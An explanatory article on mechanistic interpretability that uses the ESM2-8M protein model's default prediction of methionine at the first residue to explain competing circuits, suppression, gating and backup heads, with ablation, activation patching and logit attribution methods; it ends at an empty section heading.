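# Competing circuits and suppressed positional priors in transformer language models

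## Positional priors and the parts of a transformer that produce them

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and scores the candidate symbols for a given position. Most current language models are transformers, and biologists train the same kind of network on proteins, where the symbols are amino acids. A positional prior is a preference that depends on a symbol's position rather than on the symbols around it. Part of the network can carry such a preference without it appearing in the output, because the rest of the network outweighs or blocks it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has methods for detecting this.

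Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, tested a small protein model, ESM2-8M, on 500 proteins that don't begin with methionine. When they hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine in most cases. They also tried a mixed set of 63 sequences, made up of real proteins, shuffled proteins, random strings, and a few unusual cases such as one amino acid repeated many times. Methionine was the top prediction for 57 of them and the second for the other six. But when they hid an amino acid further along the chain, methionine was never the top prediction. This might be because the circuit behind the methionine prediction is inactive at later positions, or because it is active there but something else outweighs it.

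The preference has an obvious origin, since cells start every protein with methionine. *MetAP1 and MetAP2 drive cell selectivity for a potent anti-cancer agent* reports that up to two thirds of proteins then lose it. *N-terminal modifications as fate switches in neurodegeneration* gives the main rule: an enzyme removes the methionine when the next amino acid is small and uncharged. "Methionine comes first" is therefore too simple a rule for finished proteins, because whether they keep their methionine depends on their sequence.

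### From tokens to scores

A language model splits its input into units called tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". In ESM2, each residue, or amino acid in the protein chain, is one token.

Chatbots generate text by next-token prediction. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and the model scores candidates for the next token. To write more than one token, it adds the chosen token to the input and runs again. ESM2 instead learned by masked prediction, in which a mask token replaces a residue and the model scores candidates for that position using the residues on both sides. Hugging Face's model card, *ESM-2*, shows a protein with its twenty-first residue masked and lists six versions of the model, from one with 48 layers and 15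 billion parameters down to the one studied here, which has six layers and 8 million parameters.

Inside the network, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every later component adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as nothing more than a sum:

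$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

The additions to the sum come from attention heads and MLPs. A later component can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. For the position it is updating, $i$, it multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query. For every position $j$ it may draw on, it computes a key and a value in the same way. The dot product of the query with each key measures how well the two match, and a normalising step turns these match scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

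$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Each layer of ESM2-8M has twenty attention heads. In each head, the queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and the values and output matrix determine what it adds. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. This matters for positional priors because a head might be able to push strongly towards methionine but add none of that push at most positions, where its query matches some other key.

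The other component of each layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. MLPs are harder to interpret, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into one score per candidate token. This score is the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

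$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the token probabilities. Adding five to every logit changes none of them, but a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, two components that push the logits in opposite directions can both contribute. No separate component is needed to select between them, and the token with the highest total is the most probable. Real models also rescale the vector along the way, which Elhage and colleagues set aside, so the contributions don't add as cleanly in practice.

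### How a model can tell which position is first

ESM2 places a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every protein. The token does not represent an amino acid, and people who use protein models often discard its vector. Jedryszek and Crook found that the methionine circuit depends on the BOS token.

The attention calculation above contains no information about order. ESM2 supplies that with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, a method that *LeRoPE* (2026) credits to Su and colleagues (2021). RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives the consequence for vectors of two numbers. Let $R(\phi)$ be a rotation by the angle $\phi$, and put the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$. Their dot product after rotation is

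$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

Undoing the first rotation and applying the second is the same as rotating once by the difference between their angles. Position therefore affects the match score only through the distance between the two tokens. If $q$ and $k$ stay the same, moving both tokens by a hundred places leaves the score unchanged.

Rotary position embeddings split longer vectors into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at its own speed. A head in ESM2-8M has eight pairs. The fastest completes a rotation about every six tokens, and the slowest takes nearly 20,000. The fastest pair separates neighbouring positions sharply, but because its angle nearly repeats every six tokens, it can barely distinguish the first residue from the seventh on its own.

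A mechanism sensitive only to distance can single out an absolute position because the BOS token is always at the beginning, so one step after BOS is always the first position in the protein.

### Circuits, and how to intervene on them

A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together produce a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient for the behaviour, without claiming to have found the smallest such set.

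Researchers can look for a circuit by reading the model's internal vectors, or by changing them and seeing how the output changes. Reading gives weaker evidence because, as Lincroft and colleagues explain, it can reveal that information is present at some layer even if the model doesn't use it.

In ablation, the simplest change, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its output on some other input, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zeros, since zero has no special role in the network. Ablation is also imprecise. A component active on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" might be tracking that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, or that the sentence is about a location, and removing the component disturbs all of these at once.

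Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first, and saves its internal activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the second input, replacing one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. Suppose the first input is "The Louvre is in" and the second is "The Colosseum is in". If the patch shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark. If the first input were instead the Colosseum prompt in Italian, the same procedure would find activations that carry information about the language.

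Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. For ESM2-8M, Jedryszek and Crook used the same protein in both runs, masking the first residue in one and an internal residue in the other. They copied activations from the first run into the second, so their patches test which activations are sufficient to bring methionine back.

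### Two meanings of "positional prior"

The methionine preference is a tendency to predict one particular token, methionine, at the first position. Most work on text models studies a different effect, usually called position bias, in which the model gives extra weight to whatever appears at a certain point in its input, regardless of its content.

The second kind is clearest in multiple-choice questions. In *SCOPE* (2025), which tested models that newer ones have since replaced, the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to pick the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar bias in every reward model it tested (reward models score another model's answers during training), and nearly all of them favoured the first option. The architecture may be part of the cause. *On the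 Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that when each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, the influence of the earliest tokens compounds from layer to layer, and that relative position encodings such as RoPE only partly offset this.

The two kinds are easy to confuse. A model that answers "A" too often may favour the first option or the letter itself. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four slots and found that some models avoided option D, but the design could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the slot. The methionine case is less ambiguous because there is no list to choose from, and a general bias towards methionine would also have appeared at internal positions.

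A mechanism that explains one kind of positional prior may not explain the other. A text model that overweights the first option is biased in where it takes information from, and it may have no fixed output to suppress.

### The logit gap and the top-1 rate

Two measurements recur in work on the methionine circuit. The logit gap is the logit of the token of interest minus the logit of its strongest rival:

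$$\text{gap} = z_{\text{token}} - \max_{s \neq \text{token}} z_s$$

A positive gap means the token is the model's top prediction. The top-1 rate is the share of inputs with a positive gap. Jedryszek and Crook call these the M-gap and the M-rate, where M is the letter code for methionine.

The rate records only which side of zero each gap falls on. Suppose that an ablation lowers methionine's gap by 2.0 in each of three proteins (the numbers are invented):

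| Protein | Gap before | Gap after | Methionine still on top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.7 | no |

The ablation reduced the gap by the same amount in all three proteins, but the top-1 rate fell only from 100% to 67% because the gap crossed zero only in protein 3. If protein 3's gap had started at 2.3, the rate would have stayed at 100%.

Jedryszek and Crook saw the same thing in the model when they put a growing chain of alanines after a masked first residue. Alanine's logit climbed steadily as the chain grew, while methionine's stayed roughly level. Methionine remained the top prediction until the chain reached nine or ten residues, when alanine overtook it.

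How often methionine ranks first depends on how the individual gaps spread around zero, which the average gap does not show. In the main comparison, masking the first residue gave an average gap of 3.73, which makes methionine about 42 times as probable as its nearest rival, and a rate of 100%. Masking internal positions gave −2.10 and 0%. Between these extremes, two different interventions at internal positions each raised the average gap to 1.99, but one gave a rate of 93% and the other 89%. A weaker intervention left the average gap slightly negative, at −0.19, yet methionine still came first in 41% of cases.

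### Confident defaults

A high probability for methionine could reflect evidence in the particular protein, or it could be a stored default that the model applies to any protein. The output looks the same either way, but the difference matters to a biologist using it to plan an experiment. For ESM2-8M, the evidence points strongly to a default. Of the 63 mixed sequences, 35 were shuffled proteins or random strings with no real biological beginning to recognise, and the model ranked methionine first in every one.

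Predicting the most common answer is sensible when there is little other evidence, and it will be right for most proteins in a database. But the prediction stays the same for many of the proteins that begin with something else, and those are the proteins where a biologist would learn something from the answer.

A default can also be active when the model's output doesn't show it. When a chain of twenty alanines follows the masked first residue, ESM2-8M predicts alanine at the first position. Jedryszek and Crook masked random residues inside the chain and found that methionine became the top prediction again once eight to ten positions in total were masked, although methionine's logit had stayed about the same throughout.

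## Three ways a circuit can be kept from deciding the output

In the alanine chains, methionine lost the first position because alanine's logit rose above methionine's, which hardly moved. A token can also lose because a component lowers its logit, or because an earlier component keeps the circuit that favours it from writing much. All three change which token comes first, so telling them apart requires knowing how much each component adds to each token's logit.

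### A logit as a sum of contributions

Most transformers normalise the final residual vector before they read logits from it. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, researchers can fold every step except the division into neighbouring layers. Because the residual vector is a sum, the logit of token $t$ is one too:

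$$z_t = b_t + \sum_c d_c(t), \qquad d_c(t) = \frac{c \cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ runs over the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs, $u_t$ is the vector that the unembedding uses to score token $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. $d_c(t)$ is the component's direct contribution to the token's score, and researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. It works only if everything after the last layer is linear apart from the division, as in GPT-2.

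Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Suppose the methionine circuit contributes 4 to methionine's logit, and an experimenter removes a component that contributes nothing to it. If the removal lowers $\sigma$ by a fifth, the circuit's 4 becomes 5. Methionine's logit rises, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the component had been suppressing it. Ignoring the constants, the rescaling can't change which token has the highest logit, because it multiplies every difference between logits by the same factor.

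Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, over 1,000 text passages, they calculated the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with $\sigma$ fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final vector, recomputed $\sigma$, and measured how far the logit moved. The two figures differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, the difference was zero. In models with LayerNorm, the usual workaround is to reuse the $\sigma$ from the intact run, so that a change in a token's logit reflects only the components' outputs.

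### Outvoting, direct suppression and upstream gating

Suppose one circuit favours methionine and a competing circuit keeps methionine from ranking first. The competing circuit could do this in three ways, which a toy example with invented numbers can illustrate.

In outvoting, the competitor raises a rival token's logit and leaves methionine's unchanged. Suppose the circuit gives methionine a logit of 4 and the competitor raises alanine's from 1 to 6, so alanine wins by 2. If the experimenter removes the competitor, alanine's logit falls back to 1 and methionine wins by 3.

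In direct suppression, the competitor writes a vector that lowers methionine's logit. The circuit still contributes 4, but the competitor contributes −5, so methionine ends at −1, below alanine's 1. As before, removing the competitor leaves methionine at 4 and alanine at 1.

In upstream gating, the competitor acts earlier and changes the circuit's inputs, so the circuit itself writes little or nothing. Suppose the circuit ends in a head that would add 5 to methionine if it attended fully to the BOS token. The gate alters the head's query, which lowers its attention to BOS to 0.1, so the head adds only 0.5 and alanine wins with 1. When the experimenter removes the gate, attention rises to 0.8 and the head adds 4, so the result is again 4 for methionine and 1 for alanine.

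The winner flips from alanine to methionine in all three cases. The logit gap doesn't separate them well either, since it goes from −2 to 3 under both outvoting and direct suppression. What differs is where the change comes from:

| When the competitor is removed | Methionine's logit | Alanine's logit | Circuit's attention to BOS | Circuit's contribution to methionine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoting | 4 → 4 | 6 → 1 | no change | 4 → 4 |
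| Direct suppression | −1 → 4 | 1 → 1 | no change | 4 → 4 |
| Upstream gating | 0.5 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 0.1 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 4 |

Removing the competitor raises methionine's logit under both direct suppression and gating, so the logit alone can rule out pure outvoting but can't distinguish the other two. That requires measuring the circuit's own output. The head's attention is a less reliable sign, because a gate might leave it on BOS and change the information stored there instead. Path patching, a form of activation patching that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for such questions, offers another check. It lets a change in the competitor reach only one later component, or only the output. A direct suppressor lowers methionine's logit even if the circuit never receives its signal, whereas a gate acts only through the circuit.

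Real competing circuits may combine these roles. A single head could lower the methionine logit by 2 and raise the alanine logit by 3, and the changes in the individual logits would show how much each effect contributed.

Individual logits are hard to compare because only the differences between them affect the output. Subtracting 5 from both logits in the outvoting case turns 4 and 6 into −1 and 1, the same numbers as in the direct suppression case. With only two candidate tokens, the two cases would therefore produce the same output. They differ because there are other tokens to compare with. Suppose the remaining eighteen amino acids all have a logit of 0. Methionine is then second, behind alanine, under outvoting and last under direct suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest centring the logits so that their mean is zero, which takes the other tokens into account. After centring, removing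 the competitor moves methionine from 3.5 to 3.75 under outvoting and from −1 to 3.75 under direct suppression.

ESM2-8M ranked methionine second on all six of the repetitive sequences where it failed to rank it first. By this test, those failures look more like outvoting than strong direct suppression, though partial gating could also leave methionine second, as it does in the toy example.

### Two uses of the word "suppression"

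Removing components can make methionine the top prediction even if those components had not been suppressing it. Under outvoting, they had no effect on methionine's score but may have raised alanine's. A study that reports only the new top prediction therefore doesn't establish suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that the difference between two logits can grow because the correct answer's logit rose or because the incorrect answer's fell. They advise checking each logit separately, since raising one token and lowering another are likely to involve different mechanisms.

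On new inputs, an outvoted prior should return wherever the context gives little support to any competing token, as methionine did when Jedryszek and Crook masked enough of the alanine chain. A directly suppressed token could stay low even then if the suppressor doesn't depend on the context.

Jedryszek and Crook think ESM2-8M needs no explicit inhibition. In their account, the methionine circuit contributes a roughly constant signal at the first position, and other circuits sometimes produce a stronger one. They describe methionine in the repetitive sequences as "merely outvoted", but also write that competing circuits "suppress" methionine at internal positions. The two statements are compatible if "suppress" means only that the competing signals are stronger.

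They tested their account with an injection experiment on L6H8, the last-layer attention head that writes most of the methionine signal. They took its activations from sequences where methionine won and inserted them into chains of a single repeated amino acid, where it lost, but methionine didn't recover in any of the chains. If those chains had silenced L6H8, restoring its normal output should have helped, so the result counts against gating of that head as the main cause. It doesn't distinguish outvoting from direct suppression, because a normal methionine signal would lose under either. The better evidence for outvoting is that the methionine logit stayed level in the alanine experiments, though this covers only the first position.

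The case for pure outvoting is weaker at internal positions. L6H8 pays less attention to BOS there, and Jedryszek and Crook describe rotary encoding as a gate on the circuit. When they gave the head the query it would have formed at the first position, methionine became the top prediction in 93% of cases with every competitor still in place, as one would expect if gating were a large part of the explanation. They infer competition at internal positions mainly from isolating the circuit, which made methionine the top prediction in 41% of cases, up from 0%. That figure measures only how often methionine ranked first, so by itself it is consistent with all three mechanisms.

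Research on text models often uses "suppression" in a narrower sense, to mean directly lowering a token's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines negative heads as attention heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. The one it studies in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers predict that the word will be repeated, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". Describing ESM2-8M in terms of this direct suppression would imply that a component lowers methionine's logit, which the methionine experiments haven't shown.

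### When either of two safeguards is enough

The cases so far involve only one competitor. If there are two, and each is enough to keep the model from predicting methionine, removing just one leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who tests components one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so judged by what happens when one throw is removed, neither of them broke it. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown.

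Preemption is well documented in language models, where backup heads take over when an experimenter ablates the head that normally does a job. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He suggests that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference.

Detecting either pattern takes a two-by-two design. Call the competitors $K_1$ and $K_2$. The experimenter runs the model in four conditions: intact, with $K_1$ removed, with $K_2$ removed, and with both removed. If $Y$ is the outcome in each condition, such as methionine's top-1 rate or its logit gap, the interaction is

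$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{K_1} - Y_{K_2} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

where the subscript shows what the experimenter removed. This equals the effect of removing both competitors minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero if the effects add. If each competitor is sufficient to block methionine, the top-1 rate is 0 in the first three conditions and 1 in the last, so $I = 1$.

A positive interaction in the top-1 rate doesn't show that the competitors interact inside the network, so the choice of outcome matters. The next table gives methionine's logit gap in three invented cases. Methionine always has a logit of 4, and each rival has 1 before any competitor adds to it.

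| Removed | $K_1$ and $K_2$ each add 5 to alanine | $K_1$ adds 5 to alanine, $K_2$ adds 5 to leucine | $K_2$ adds 5 to alanine only if $K_1$ is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −7 | −2 | −2 |
| $K_1$ only | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| $K_2$ only | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction $I$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Methionine wins only in the "both" row in all three cases, so the top-1 rate gives the same interaction for each. The logit gap shows that when two competitors support alanine, their effects add. Each removal shifts the gap by 5 in methionine's favor, but one removal alone isn't enough to change the winner.

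The gap can miss a competitor's effect when the competitors support different rivals. Removing alanine's supporter, $K_1$, leaves leucine at 6 and the gap at −2. Here too the components act independently, and the individual logits would show the effect, because alanine's falls from 6 to 1. This could easily happen in a protein model, where nineteen other amino acids can outrank methionine.

The backup case is the only one in which a component changes what it does. Removing $K_1$ leaves the logits for methionine and alanine unchanged because $K_2$ fully compensates. To detect the compensation, the experimenter would have to see that $K_2$'s output had risen from 0 to 5.

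### What the interaction can reveal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures an example in GPT-2 Small. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much of the signal for that name. The model's logit for the correct name exceeds its logit for the other by 2.57 on average. Ablating the three heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. These heads support an answer, whereas competing circuits would block one, but the effects combine in the same way.

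The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such interactions by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs' effects. In GPT-2 Small, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output shifted. With AND gates, removing two connections shifted the output about as much as removing one. With OR gates, removing one had very little effect, and with ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

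The OR result follows partly from the method. Chen and colleagues classed a connection as OR when a search that breaks a working run missed it but a search that restores a broken run found it. Removing a connection that the first search misses probably has little effect. They also found that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests looking for duplicate safeguards among components with similar functions.

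If either of two safeguards is enough to keep a circuit from deciding the output, they form an OR gate, and removing both should have a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. Researchers use the word "redundancy" inconsistently here. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats any departure from additivity as the signature of redundancy and cites backup heads as a case. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which examines medical language models, applies the term to joint effects smaller than the sum, on the grounds that the two components overlap. Its one clear case is AlphaMed-8B, in which removing a set of heads and a set of MLP units together had about 24% less effect than the separate removals would predict. However, an AND gate would produce the same shortfall, and the measurement has not been replicated. Reporting the results for all four conditions (neither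 removed, each removed alone, and both removed) is therefore safer than reporting a label.

Mueller also recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive, as well as ablating it where it is active. For competitors, this means starting from a run in which methionine wins and adding each competitor alone. If either competitor is sufficient, adding it should block methionine, even though removing it from the intact model had no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one finds both inputs to an OR gate, while copying in the other direction finds neither.

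A two-by-two design can miss a set of more than two safeguards. If three safeguards each suffice, removing any one or two changes nothing, so the interaction for every pair is zero. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a function that depends on whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. Some standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero, and others give misleading non-zero scores, because the inputs matter only as a group of three. Aghilar and colleagues therefore calculate the four-condition difference in many contexts, with different sets of other components present or absent. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the 120 attention heads in ESM2-8M make 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples.

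Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They measure each remaining head's effect with the known set in place and again with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that measuring single components in the intact model can't always identify backups, because a completely dormant backup can look identical to a component that does nothing. In GPT-2 Small, their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted. Applying this method to a suppressed prior would require at least one known competitor,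 and Jedryszek and Crook have not yet identified one in ESM2-8M.

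## What logits can suggest about competition and what they cannot show

The logits give the first hints that ESM2-8M contains components that compete with the methionine circuit, but how much they can show depends on how the experimenter obtains them.

The weakest evidence comes from observation, which means running the model on a range of inputs and looking at the logits. In an input experiment, the experimenter changes the sequence step by step and records how the logits change. This can establish which features of the sequence affect the prediction, but the evidence about components is only correlational, because changing the sequence alters the activity of nearly all of them at once and any of them could have moved the logits. In a component experiment, the experimenter keeps the sequence fixed and changes one part of the network by ablation or patching.

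Jedryszek and Crook also describe evidence from logits as correlational and rest their claim of competition on isolating the circuit. Yet their advice to people who use protein models relies on observation alone. They suggest that closely spaced logits point to genuine competition between circuits, while a dominant logit indicates that one circuit is largely unopposed. Neither inference is safe, because different computations can produce the same logits. If a single head adds 3 to the logits for both leucine and isoleucine, the two may end up close together even though no circuits are competing. A dominant logit of 4 could come from one circuit that adds 4, or from one that adds 10 while others subtract 6.

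### Growing and masking the alanine chain

The tests on the 500 proteins and the 63 mixed sequences were observations. In the mixed set, another residue scored higher than methionine only when the sequence repeated a single residue, such as alanine or glycine. The two alanine experiments were input experiments that varied the amount of repetition.

Jedryszek and Crook lengthened the chain after the masked first residue from one alanine to twenty. In the masking experiment, they masked progressively more of a twenty-residue sequence and averaged the results over 50 random masking orders. Methionine's logit stayed roughly level in both experiments, while alanine's rose as the chain grew and fell as the number of masks increased.

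The two crossovers happened at similar numbers of visible alanines. In the growing chain, alanine overtook methionine at nine or ten alanines. In the masking experiment, methionine returned to first place when eight to ten of the twenty residues were masked, which left ten to twelve alanines visible. Masking never changed the sequence length, so length alone can't explain why alanine's logit fell. The number of visible alanines seems to be what matters.

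The curves fit outvoting, and they count against any mechanism that lowers methionine's total logit at the first position as alanines accumulate. But a level total doesn't mean that the contributions behind it are level. The invented numbers below give methionine the same logit in a short chain and a long one, for different reasons:

| What happens as the chain grows | Methionine's logit, short chain | Methionine's logit, long chain |
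|---|---|---|
| The methionine circuit writes the same amount | 5 | 5 |
| The circuit writes more, and a suppressor offsets the increase | 5 − 0 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| The circuit writes more, and the final normalisation divides by more | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |

The first row is the simplest explanation and probably the best guess, because the other two require increases and decreases that happen to match over the whole range of lengths. But the logits alone can't rule out the other two.

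The rise in alanine's logit is just as hard to trace. One head that copies nearby residues could produce it, or dozens of components could each add a little. The source may also overlap with the methionine circuit. An attention head writes a weighted average of what it reads, so one head could in principle raise methionine's logit by attending to the BOS token and alanine's by attending to the chain. The term "competing circuits" would then be misleading, because the same component would produce both effects.

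Alanine is only one of the six amino acids whose repeats beat methionine, and the other five may not do so in the same way.

### Reading a logit component by component

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into the direct contributions of the network's components. It changes nothing in the network, so it is still observation, although a more detailed kind.

To compare two tokens, such as methionine and alanine, an experimenter can project each component's output onto methionine's unembedding vector minus alanine's. A component scores +2 if it raises methionine's logit by 2, lowers alanine's by 2, or does some of each for a total of 2. The experimenter therefore needs a separate score for each token to tell whether the component promotes methionine, directly suppresses alanine, or does both.

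The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same readout to the running total. The experimenter takes the residual vector after some layer, passes it through the final normalisation and the unembedding as though the network ended there, and notes which token has the highest logit. Repeating this for every layer shows when a token becomes the top prediction. The lens gives the logits after each layer, while direct logit attribution divides the final logits among the components.

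Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used both on an eight-layer model they had trained to solve Sudoku. Each of its main tokens places one digit in one cell. They applied the lens just before the last MLP for cells where only one digit was still possible. The correct digit already ranked first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.77% of cases.

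The last MLP had 91 neurons (the individual units of an MLP) that each responded when a particular cell had one possible digit left. Attribution showed that each neuron raised the logits of all nine digits for that cell by nearly the same amount, so the rankings within the cell don't show its effect. The neuron determines which cell to fill next, after earlier layers have determined the digit. Someone who saw only the correct digit's logit rise sharply might have concluded that the neuron had picked the digit.

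Kniazev and Fijalkow checked this by ablation. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, they removed the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The correct digit's logit there fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell's digit rose by about 0.7. The attribution had correctly identified which logit was boosted but put the boost at only 3.00, probably because it used the neuron's output weights and not how strongly the neuron was firing.

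### Effects that the readout misses

Both methods treat every vector as if it went straight to the output, so a component that works by changing what later components do can score close to zero. For example, if an upstream gate turns the methionine head's attention away from BOS, the head's score drops, but the gate's own score may show no effect.

Logits can also mislead about early and middle layers, because what these layers write may not be in a form that the unembedding can read. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared what components in the middle of a network wrote with what the components reading them responded to. The two were uncorrelated (−0.02) when the written vectors were expressed as output tokens, but the correlation rose to 0.28 when both were expressed in the reading layer's own terms. The usual readout had made real connections look absent, so a near-zero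 score for an early component is poor evidence that it plays no part.

Normalisation can distort the logit lens as well as attribution, because the lens applies the final normalisation to vectors that later layers have not yet processed.

A later component can also erase what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small text model with four layers. They measured how much of a vector $b$ remains in another vector $a$ with a projection ratio:

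$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ was the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, and $a$ was the residual vector at later points. The ratio was about 1 from when the head wrote its output through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote roughly the negative of L0H2's output.

The six heads were responding to L0H2. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input those heads use to form their values, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, so most of the erasure disappeared. Such erasure may free space in the residual stream for other information, as Elhage and colleagues suggested earlier, and may have nothing to do with choosing a token.

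Direct logit attribution does not account for the erasure when it scores L0H2. If the head's output points towards the word "bottom", the method gives L0H2 a positive score for "bottom" and the six later heads negative scores, so L0H2 appears to promote the word and the later heads appear to suppress it. In 30 text samples, the scores of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect on average.

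Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts designed to mislead the method. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". L0H2 received a substantial score for preferring "bottom" to "top". When they replaced the input to L0H2 with unrelated text 300 times, its score hardly changed, while the scores of the four other heads they tested changed a great deal. L0H2 was evidently not using the prompt to work out the answer.

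That test needs care when the subject is a positional prior. We would expect a circuit with a fixed preference for methionine to make the same contribution whatever the text, though this would be suspicious in a head that should respond to text about cupboards. The projection ratio is more useful here because it measures whether the contribution persists to the output. Janiak and colleagues also recommend two remedies. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers also won't help much, because the token of interest is always methionine, but activation patching does apply.

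This error is less likely to affect L6H8, the methionine head, because only one MLP comes after it. A competitor in an earlier layer has more MLPs after it, so its score could be mostly an artefact of erasure.

### Opposing contributions without a rival

Large contributions against the winning token seem to be normal, even without a known case of erasure. In eighteen language models, Oskin split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the token came to a median of seven times the net total, so each unit of net support was the difference between about eight units for the token and seven against it. In the model Oskin studied most closely, the ratio was about twenty.

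Oskin argues that this opposition is mostly a by-product of carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised, rather than a rival circuit. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives, whatever token the model is about to predict. In the closely studied model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, eight neurons or channels were enough to produce the original token after Oskin zeroed all the others at that position. Eight chosen at random never produced it in 115 predictions.

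The eight-component result doesn't settle whether the opposition was a competing circuit, because removing a competitor that already loses in the intact model would also leave the winner in place. The finding about the fixed linear function is better evidence against competition, since a competing circuit should depend on which tokens are in contention.

In ESM2-8M, a negative methionine score wouldn't be enough to identify a component as a competitor, because components with negative scores would probably also appear at the first position, where the model usually predicts methionine.

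### When ablation confirms the attribution

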